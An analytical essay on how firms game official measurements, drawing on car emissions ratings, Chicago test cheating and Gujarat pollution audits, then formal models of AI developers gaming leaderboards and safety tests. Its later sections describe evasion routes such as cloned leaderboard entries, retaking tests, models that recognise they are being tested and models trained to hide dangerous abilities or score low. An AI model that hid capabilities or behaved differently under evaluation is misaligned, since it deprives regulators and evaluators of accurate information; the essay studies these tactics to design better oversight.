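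Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry meters that record fuel use and distance. When the ICCT used drivers' records to report a 14% gap between advertised and actual emissions, the carmakers' association ACEA objected that the data was "not fully representative". ACEA said the meters were the only official source and had not yet collected enough data, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. Meter data from almost 8 million cars has since shown a larger gap than the drivers' records, probably because it includes more company cars.

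Plug-in hybrids, which can run on electricity or fuel, have a far larger gap for a different reason. Their official rating assumes that owners drive mostly on electricity, and many do not. Carmakers benefit from this assumption without having to alter the test car. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that the EU plans to correct the assumption further in 2027, but carmakers want that change cancelled. Firms can therefore also protect a favourable measure by lobbying.

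Regulators could use the meters to correct for gaming without needing a perfect test. Under current law, the European Commission must assess a mechanism that would adjust each carmaker's result from 2030 according to what its cars emit on the road. If the mechanism worked well, it would cancel most of what a carmaker gained by taping over seams.

### Who gains from a false rating

Reynaert and Sallee also studied how gaming affects car buyers. A buyer who believes a false rating may choose a car that costs more to run than expected. But gaming costs a carmaker less than complying honestly, and the carmaker passes some of the saving on through lower prices. In their simulations of the European market, the price effect was about ten times as large as the loss from mistaken choices, so buyers gained overall even when they believed the false ratings. The harm fell on everyone affected by the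 extra emissions.

Without regulation, the result reverses because carmakers can charge more for a car that looks economical. Buyers lose from both the higher price and their mistaken choice of car. The simulations also suggest that regulation roughly triples the profit a single firm makes from gaming when all its rivals are honest.

If the same holds for AI, a legal threshold would strengthen developers' incentive to game evaluations and make customers less likely to object. Customers who would complain about an inflated leaderboard score have less reason to object to a false safety score that lets them use a capable model sooner or more cheaply, especially if other people bear the risk. The size of these effects in the car market is a poor guide to their size in AI, and nobody has made the same calculation for AI.

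### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Some teachers and school officials responded to high-stakes tests by tampering with the results. The economist Steven Levitt, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Teacher cheating* (2004), describes how they might change pupils' answers or fill in those left blank.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for two signs of teacher cheating in the Chicago public schools. One was an unusually large gain in a class's scores, followed by an unusually small gain or a fall the next year, when the false boost had disappeared. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or pupils missing easy questions but getting the hardest ones right.

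Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the method combines them. If 5% of honest classes showed each sign by chance and the two signs were independent, only 0.25% would show both.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true rate may be higher because their method could miss careful cheating. A closely monitored retest supported the method. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged, while other classes with large gains kept them.

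Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The researchers warn in particular about incentive systems with "bright line rules", where a small difference in score decides the outcome. A published capability threshold for AI models would be such a rule.

A retest of the same type reveals altered answers but not teaching that focused narrowly on the test. Fresh AI benchmarks such as GSM1k have the same limitation. To detect narrow teaching, researchers need a different test of the same subject, with no stakes, so that schools have no reason to prepare for it. A gain that appears only on the official test would then suggest that pupils had learned little beyond how to do well on that test.

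A pattern like the one in Chicago's answers can also appear in AI benchmark results. A model that solves a benchmark's hardest items but fails its easy ones may have memorised some of the answers. A regulator could check for this if it received the results for every item instead of only a total.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, for example, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory audited, cost around 40,000.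 Many auditors cannot have been taking all the required measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform together with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and kept the old system for one. For the other, they changed four rules:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
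2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

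The colleges also repeated some readings in the group under the old system, which allowed a comparison of reported and real pollution there. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the auditors' reports, 73% of readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the colleges' repeat readings, 19% fell in that range and 59% were above the limit.

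Economists call such a cluster of results beside a threshold "bunching". The auditors had evidently invented or altered many readings, because the backchecks did not show the same cluster. They would have shown it if the cluster had an innocent cause, such as factories cleaning up just enough to comply or the regulator setting the limit at a level that most factories could just meet. A reading just below the limit makes a factory look compliant and attracts less attention than a very low one.

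Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors. But some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

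Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other group about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

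Honest reports changed what factories did mainly where severe penalties were likely to follow. The regulator threatened a factory with closure or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who is well paid but never checked could keep the money and invent the readings, and one who is checked but relies on the factory for the next contract would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.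 The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have colluded with the auditors.

External evaluators of AI models face a similar conflict even when they take no payment, since a developer can refuse them access next time. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which may improve reporting, but Gujarat's experience suggests that much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and whether anyone repeats their work.

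### How far the comparison with AI holds

Fuel consumption means the same thing today as it did in 2001, so Díaz and colleagues could follow the gap for more than two decades. AI benchmarks can lose their value within months. This gives developers less time to learn any one test's weaknesses than carmakers had with the old driving cycle, which they worked with for roughly 20 years. But rapid change also makes gaming harder to detect, because if real ability raises scores by 30 points in a year, outsiders will struggle to notice another five that come from gaming.

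AI seems most exposed to gaming where regulators need to check test results against real use. A car's emissions can be measured on every trip, and a dishonest rating can be detected from fuel records. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might do so once or never, and regulators cannot wait for enough cases to compare with the test. Everyday faults, such as false statements or compliance with harmful requests, are easier to count. Developers' records of conversations could serve the same purpose as fuel records, but the developers hold them and they contain private information. A regulator would need a legal right to see samples, with protection for users.

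AI models are in some ways easier to retest than cars. Copies of a model are identical, whereas two cars of the same type differ slightly, and a tester can repeat an automated benchmark thousands of times. Anyone can test a model with downloadable weights. Tests of dangerous capabilities cost more, because they may need experts and weeks of elicitation. The developer of a closed model may also be able to tell when the model is being tested. The backchecks in Gujarat worked partly because nobody announced them. An AI regulator could imitate this by sending test questions through ordinary customer accounts, but it would then face the same safeguards as any customer and might miss what the model can do without them.

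**Number of firms.** Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so a regulator could examine each one closely, which Gujarat's regulator could not do with some 20,000 factories. But statistical methods lose power with so few firms. Suppose that five developers report results against a legal limit, and that an honest result has a 19% chance of falling just below it, as in the Gujarat backchecks. At least three of the five would land there by chance about 5% of the time. Even a majority of results just below the limit would be weaker evidence of gaming than the bunching among hundreds of factory readings. An evaluator that wants future work would also depend more on each developer, because there are so few.

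Regulators in Gujarat could close a factory, and Volkswagen's software was illegal in the United States, but neither prevented gaming while the chance of discovery was low. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €60 million, which may be less than it would lose by delaying a successful model. The possibility of a recall and damage to its reputation add to the deterrent. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% would increase the expected fine as much as making the fine five times as large. The Commission could use its existing access powers to work towards this.

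## Formal models of firms that respond to a score

A simple model of a regulated firm compares the expected fine with the profit from an early release. Economists and computer scientists have built more detailed models, in which firms choose what to improve, how many models to submit or how close to a legal limit to operate. These can show when a self-interested firm would game a rule, but only under stated assumptions. Evidence from leaderboards and other industries supports some of those assumptions much better than others.

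### Two qualities and one score

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They consider an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks well but can measure the results of only some of them. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test results, for instance, may get more test practice and less teaching of what the test leaves out.

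Suppose that an AI developer can improve a measured quality *m*, such as its score on a safety benchmark, and an unmeasured quality *u*, such as honesty in long conversations. Each point of *m* earns the developer a reward *p*. Each point of *u* earns it 6, because customers eventually notice. The work costs

cost = *m*²/2 + *u*²/2 + *k* × *m* × *u*

where *k* describes how the two kinds of work interact. If *k* is positive, work on one makes work on the other more expensive, for example because the same engineers do both. The developer makes the most profit when a little more work on either quality would cost exactly what it earns, so that *p* = *m* + *ku* and 6 = *u* + *km*. Solving these equations gives

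*m* = (*p* − 6*k*) / (1 − *k*²) and *u* = (6 − *kp*) / (1 − *k*²)

| Interaction | *m* and *u* if *p* = 6 | *m* and *u* if *p* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) | 4 and 4 | 8 and 2 |
| No interaction (*k* = 0) | 6 and 6 | 9 and 6 |
| The tasks help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 12 and 12 | 16 and 14 |

When the tasks compete, raising the reward from 6 to 9 doubles the score and halves the unmeasured quality. The total value to the public rises from 8 to 10 if it values both qualities equally, but falls from 16 to 14 if it values the unmeasured one three times as much.

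The result depends on *k*, and the evidence on it is mixed. Models that score well on one capability benchmark tend to score well on others, which might mean that improving at one task helps with the others. But the same pattern could appear even if a developer's projects compete for computing power, because a developer with more of it can improve at every task. Refusals show a clearer conflict. A regulator who rewards only the refusal of harmful requests should expect models to refuse more harmless ones too.

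In this model, an employer who cannot measure the second task may do best to weaken the reward for the first. The alternative is to reward both tasks. If the developer in the example earned 9 for each point of either quality, it would choose 6 points of each, even when the tasks compete.

### Entering the same model twice

A developer can benefit from chance on Chatbot Arena by privately testing many variants and publishing the best. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a developer also gains by publicly entering identical models. They assume that each developer wants the top model on the leaderboards it cares about, which might rank all models, only open ones or only cheap ones.

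An extra copy of a model receives its own votes, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. It also becomes a new opponent for every other model, which can shift their scores in either direction. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, the first effect outweighs the second for any model that has a real chance of coming first but is not certain to. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them enters five copies, that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

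For a more realistic estimate, they treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities and simulated new votes. In the coding, expert and multi-turn categories, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, one extra copy moved some models up about eight places. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, where pairs had more votes, and almost zero for the very best and worst models.

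Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models before their scores are known. The platform calculates scores as usual, then lowers any model's score that exceeds the score of a model its developer ranked higher. Suppose that two copies of a model, A and B, each have an equal chance of scoring 1290 or 1310. Under ordinary ranking, the developer's best score averages 1305, just as with two variants tested in private. If the developer has ranked A first, B can't finish above A, so the best score is A's, which averages 1300.

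The guarantee is approximate. With enough models and votes, a developer can gain only a little by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, and the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair. If developers rank their models correctly, the adjustment never increases the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, copies gained almost nothing on average, though a few models still rose by up to two places. The final ranking was usually closer to the true ranking, even when developers made many mistakes in ranking their own models.

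But developers may have a reason to rank dishonestly. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly worse open one, and can win only the leaderboard for open models. If it ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will also lower the open model's score, so the company would rather rank the open model first. The platform can remove this incentive by adjusting scores separately within each leaderboard.

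The assumption that developers care about their best model rather than their average one fits how they advertise. Hays and colleagues also show that extra copies hardly affect the other models' scores when all voters share the same preferences, but it is less clear that this holds in practice. *Leaderboard Hacking* reports that adding ten copies of the model that most helped a competitor usually raised that competitor by 1 to 7 places, and in one case from 19th to 4th. Real voters differ in their tastes, which may explain the larger effect. You-Rank-We-Rank would not prevent this, because the copies help by changing which models the competitor is compared with and need not score well themselves.

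Leaderboard operators can also correct scores for luck without developers' help. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes adjusting each score for the amount of luck expected at its rank and grouping models whose results are too close to tell apart. Adding test tasks also reduces the effect of luck, but halving the expected overstatement of the top model's score takes about four times as many tasks. Neither method reveals how many variants a developer withdrew before publication.

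### A race to overtake

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses a game in which luck plays no part. Each developer has a model of a certain true quality and can raise the model's score with extra training for the benchmark. The developer's reward depends only on its rank. The researchers ask whether the developers ever reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could gain by changing only its own choice.

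Suppose A's model would score 80 without special training and B's would score 78. First place is worth 5, each extra point costs 1, and A wins ties. If neither trains for the benchmark, B can take first place by adding three points, for a profit of 2. A can then regain the lead by adding one point. They keep adding points until B can no longer profit from taking the lead and gives up. A then has no reason to pay for extra training on its next model, but once it stops, B can profitably start again, so no pair of choices is stable.

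Chen and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally create games of this kind. If a stable outcome does exist, it ranks the models by true quality. In the example, there would be a stable outcome if B's model started six points behind, because overtaking would cost B more than the prize is worth.

They recommend tune-before-test, in which the benchmark's operator gives every model the same extra training on the type of task before testing it. Further training then adds much less to the score. If each extra point in the example cost 2 instead of 1, B would have to spend 6 to win 5, so B would not train for the test and A would not need to respond. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the only equilibrium is one in which no one trains specially for the test and the models are ranked correctly.

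The proof relies on diminishing returns, for which they give some evidence. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on one benchmark. After all five had received the same 3,000 steps of training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change their ranking. It is less certain that models have a single true ranking for the benchmark to recover. That is a reasonable approximation for general capability, but many safety benchmarks on the same subject rank models in unrelated ways.

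It is also unclear how much developers train for particular benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated model capability separately from benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results and from those on which they had not. If developers had tuned their models to the first group or reported selectively, the estimates from that group should have been higher. The difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that such effects were generally small, because a single reported result was enough to put a benchmark in the first group. The large drops in scores on modified programming tasks suggest that individual models can still depend heavily on one benchmark.

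A benchmark's designers could also make a high rank harder to rig by combining many datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the datasets as voters and the models as candidates, and calculates the smallest share of datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. Designers could use this figure to compare collections of datasets before choosing one.

### Competition across several skills

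*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that can invest in several skills at once. Each developer tries to maximise its average chance of beating a rival's model, minus the cost of its investment. The developers may differ in how much improvement they get for their money.

If all developers are equally good at turning money into each skill, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with the same strengths. Developers with different abilities may specialise. In one of the paper's examples, two developers compete on two equally weighted skills, and each improves four times as much by investing in its own strong skill as by investing in the other. Each then invests only in its strong skill and wins two thirds of the contests on it. Even the first small investment in the weak skill would return only half its cost.

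The model has a stable outcome if returns diminish quickly enough. It differs from the race to overtake partly because a small improvement brings a small gain in win rate, whereas a reward for rank jumps when one model passes another. Developers boast about rank, so the jump is realistic for publicity, but sales may follow a smoother pattern. Companies can evidently sell models that aren't first. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, models within 150 points of the Arena leader received 70% of the use that the researchers could observe.

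Raman and colleagues compared the theory with Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival, its next release typically gained 4.8 more points. But some developers kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses in every quarter. The gap between the leader and the 50th-ranked model shrank by 66% between July 2024 and September 2026.

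They do not claim that leaderboards caused these changes, which could also have come from research methods spreading between companies. Their theory also treats every gain on the leaderboard as a gain in capability, but the data would look the same if some of the catching up came from tuning models to please voters.

When scores lie close together, a few points of luck or tuning move a model past more rivals. Hays and colleagues found that copies helped most in such clusters. Crowding can therefore raise a developer's reward for gaming even if its ability to game stays the same.

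### Making non-compliant firms stay out

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) examine when a regulator can keep dangerous models off the market without inspecting their inner workings. In their scheme, a firm pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on test results. The regulator sets the terms so that compliant firms expect a profit and non-compliant firms expect a loss.

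Suppose the fee is €50 million and a licence is worth €100 million if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. A firm with a 70% chance of passing expects €70 million, so it enters. A firm with a 40% chance expects €40 million and stays away. The test can misjudge individual models and still keep the right firms out, because each firm decides before it knows its result.

The researchers prove that such a scheme can separate the two groups perfectly only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. A rule that requires more than 65% correct answers overall meets this condition, because the average of two failing scores also fails. A second, technical condition is that the set of failing results must include its own boundary.

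A checklist of minimum scores may let a firm pass by combining models that would each fail. Suppose a rule requires more than 65% in both English and Spanish. One model scores 90% in English and 50% in Spanish, and another has the opposite scores, so both fail. A firm that answers each question with one of the two, chosen at random, averages 70% in both languages and passes. If the regulator changed the rule to exclude this firm, it would also exclude an honest firm whose single model scored 70% in both, because their results would look identical.

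The mixture is an evasion if the regulator wanted to keep each of the flawed models off the market, but not if the rule was only about average accuracy, since customers do get 70% correct answers in each language. The benchmark exemption in the EU's Code of Practice is also a checklist, though its other conditions make it harder to exploit.

No regulator is known to have tried licences of this kind. The theory assumes that firms know their own chances and care only about expected profit. It also requires a test that represents how the model behaves in use, which the official test of Volkswagen's diesels failed to do for the cars.

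The choice of which firms to regulate can also change the outcome, even when nobody games the test. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for one use. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product earns the two firms 4, split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds one unit, so the product's safety level is 2.

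Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 1.9. The general developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to meet the requirement anyway and still makes a small profit. The product's safety falls to 1.9. If the regulator instead requires 1.1 from the general developer and 2.2 from the final product, each firm adds 1.1. Safety rises to 2.2 and each firm's profit rises from 3 to 3.19, because neither can leave the work to the other.

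Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator can measure safety exactly. If specialists could inflate their safety scores by 0.3 at little cost, a requirement of 2.2 would work like one of 1.9. Gaming could thus turn an adequate requirement for specialists into one that lowers safety.

### Clear rules and firms near the limit

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms over 240 periods to test whether precise rules that a computer can check encourage firms to operate just inside the legal limit. The firms choose among seven strategies, which range from doing more than the law requires to breaking it openly. They learn by trial and error which strategy pays best, and they copy profitable rivals.

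| Rules | Consumer harm (index) | Firms just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.175 | 36.7% |
| Clear and fixed | 0.202 | 41.1% |
| Clear, with ordinary updates | 0.194 | 40.9% |
| Clear, with a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.183 | 38.2% |
| Clear, with a design against gaming | 0.177 | 38.0% |

With ordinary updates, the regulator changes the limit and how often it audits when it observes harm or sees firms gathering near the limit. This reduced harm from 0.202 to 0.194 but hardly moved firms away from the limit. The regulator that learned by trial and error did better but changed its rules far more often.

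The anti-gaming design reduced harm by 0.025 compared with clear, fixed rules. It varies the audits unpredictably without increasing their expected number, and it lets the regulator intervene when a delayed and imperfect signal indicates actual harm. Most of the reduction came from the second feature. In a separate set of runs, harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without the random variation in audits, and 0.197 without the harm signal. Adding audits without either feature left harm at 0.196.

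Even the best-designed clear rules therefore produced slightly more harm than vague rules. This suggests that replacing the AI Act's open-ended criteria with a published capability threshold could increase harm unless the regulator also checks what happens after release. The result doesn't show that vague rules are better in general, because the harm index omits benefits of clarity such as cheaper legal advice.

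The size of the effects has no meaning outside the simulation, because He chose the costs and harms instead of estimating them from a real industry. The direction of the effects also depends heavily on the design, in which clearer rules help firms adjust faster and copy each other more often. Gujarat's falsified readings, which clustered below a known limit, make part of this plausible, but they don't show what would have happened under a vaguer limit. The evidence for checking outcomes is stronger, since fuel records exposed the gap in European car ratings. But these checks work only for harm that is common enough to observe.

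### Influence over the test itself

Firms can also benefit from shaping the test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that whoever controls a benchmark gains power over how the public understands AI progress. In their model, a score is the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise / *B*

*B* is the benchmark's validity, which depends on how well its items distinguish between the best models. Items that are too easy, too hard or already known to developers add little validity. If validity halves, the variance of the noise quadruples. The bias is any predictable difference between score and quality, such as the effect of contamination.

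The formula helps to show how much a developer could gain by influencing a test's design. Suppose model A solves 80% of programming items and 50% of legal ones, while model B solves 50% of programming items and 80% of legal ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, both models score 65%. If A's developer persuades the test's designers to make 60% of the items about programming, A scores 68% and B scores 62%, though neither model has changed. Developers can have a stake in a test, as OpenAI does through its ownership of FrontierMath problems, though there is no evidence that OpenAI chose problems to suit its models.

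Esposito and Zhang also expect companies to spend too little on valid tests. As models improve, only harder tasks can distinguish between them, and few experts can write those. A company that makes benchmarks pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. If it receives a fifth of the benefit, it will stop spending when another euro would still bring society €5 of benefit. The short life of recent benchmarks and the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are consistent with underinvestment but don't prove it, because a well-funded test can contain mistakes too.

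The paper recommends keeping live test items secret, which protects their value, and publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them, which lets outsiders judge whether the test is fair. It also recommends independent management and steady public funding.

### What secret tests can and cannot do

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives another reason to keep test tasks secret. An evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer has no reason to improve at anything else if the evaluator publishes a fixed list. If the tasks are instead drawn at random from a hidden collection, the developer does best to prepare for everything it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

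This works only while the developer is unsure what the collection contains, and each test reveals some of it. In the model, the upper limit on the loss to society grows in proportion to *n* / (*n* + *N*), where *n* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed per round, the limit reaches a sixth of its maximum after ten rounds and half after fifty. Using fewer tasks per round reveals less but makes the scores less reliable. The evaluator can avoid this trade-off by continually adding kinds of task it had missed.

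Truong and colleagues rely on developers overestimating how much the evaluator knows. That is plausible for a new test, but developers of frontier models often know more than the regulator does about dangerous capabilities, and may realise that they do.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that adds customers, investors and the press. It has six AI companies, one evaluator, one regulator, one media organisation, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers. Each company has a skill level in reasoning, programming, knowledge, safety, communication and independent work. The simulation lasts 40 monthly rounds, during which the companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the other actors respond to published scores and incidents. The organisations' decisions are made by language models in some runs and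 by fixed rules in others.

For each benchmark, the researchers subtract customer satisfaction from the published score. Satisfaction depends on a company's true skills, weighted by what customers need, and customers whose needs resemble the benchmark count for more. A positive difference means the score overstates customer satisfaction.

Replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed the gap between score and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The private versions could weight the six skills differently from the public ones, and the change in the gap depended on which skills gained weight. Suppose a company has 80 points in programming and 60 in communication, and its customers value both equally. Their satisfaction is 70, and a test with equal weights also gives 70. If the private version gives programming 70% of the weight, the score rises to 74 and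 the gap widens to 4 points, even though nobody has seen the test items.

Dave and colleagues built much of the gap into the simulation. Its benchmarks give reasoning and programming more weight than customers do, and its companies publish their highest score to date, so lucky results accumulate. Both features resemble current practice, since public benchmarks neglect some serious risks and companies like to report their best runs. The researchers nevertheless treat the finding as a hypothesis to test on real markets. The finding qualifies the case for secret tests, because secrecy can't correct a test that measures the wrong things.

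### How firms could respond to the remedies

The models favour quite different remedies, and a firm could adapt to every one of them.

| Remedy | Possible response by a firm |
|---|---|
| Reward more qualities, or reward the score less | Neglect whatever the regulator still does not measure |
| Make developers rank their own models | Choose the best variant in private, or enter copies one after another |
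| Give all models the same training before the test | Train on the actual test items, or refuse the necessary access |
| Make a licence's value depend on test results | Retake the test, or build a model that recognises it |
| Require safety from both general developers and specialists | Inflate the score at whichever stage has the weaker test |
| Check outcomes after release | Withhold or dispute the data |
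| Draw secret tasks at random | Work out the range of tasks from earlier rounds |
| Put independent experts in charge of the test | Lobby over appointments, funding and the choice of tasks |

Several of these responses rely on repeated attempts. Hays and colleagues warn that a developer could enter a copy of its model on Arena, watch its score, and keep entering copies until one ranks higher by luck. If each copy had a 10% chance of reaching the top, ten copies would give the developer a 65% chance of getting there at least once. Retakes would undermine the licence scheme in the same way. The firm with a 40% chance of passing would have a 78% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If it paid the fee only once, entering the market would become profitable. A regulator could prevent this by registering every attempt and counting all the results.

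A regulator could use outcome checks and secret tests together because they have different weaknesses. Secret tests can cover dangers that have not yet caused harm, and outcome checks can reveal that a test measures the wrong things. Together they would still miss a danger if its harm is too rare to count and the evaluator does not know to test for it.

The leaderboard models also assume that developers want high scores, whereas most safety rules reward low ones. Some of the remedies could still work. A developer that doesn't know which dangerous skills a test will cover would have to weaken a wide range of its model's skills to score low, including skills that customers pay for. Giving every model the same training before the test might also bring out abilities that the developer had trained its model to hide. But neither remedy would help if the developer ran the test itself and could weaken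 it, so the regulator or an independent evaluator would have to run it.
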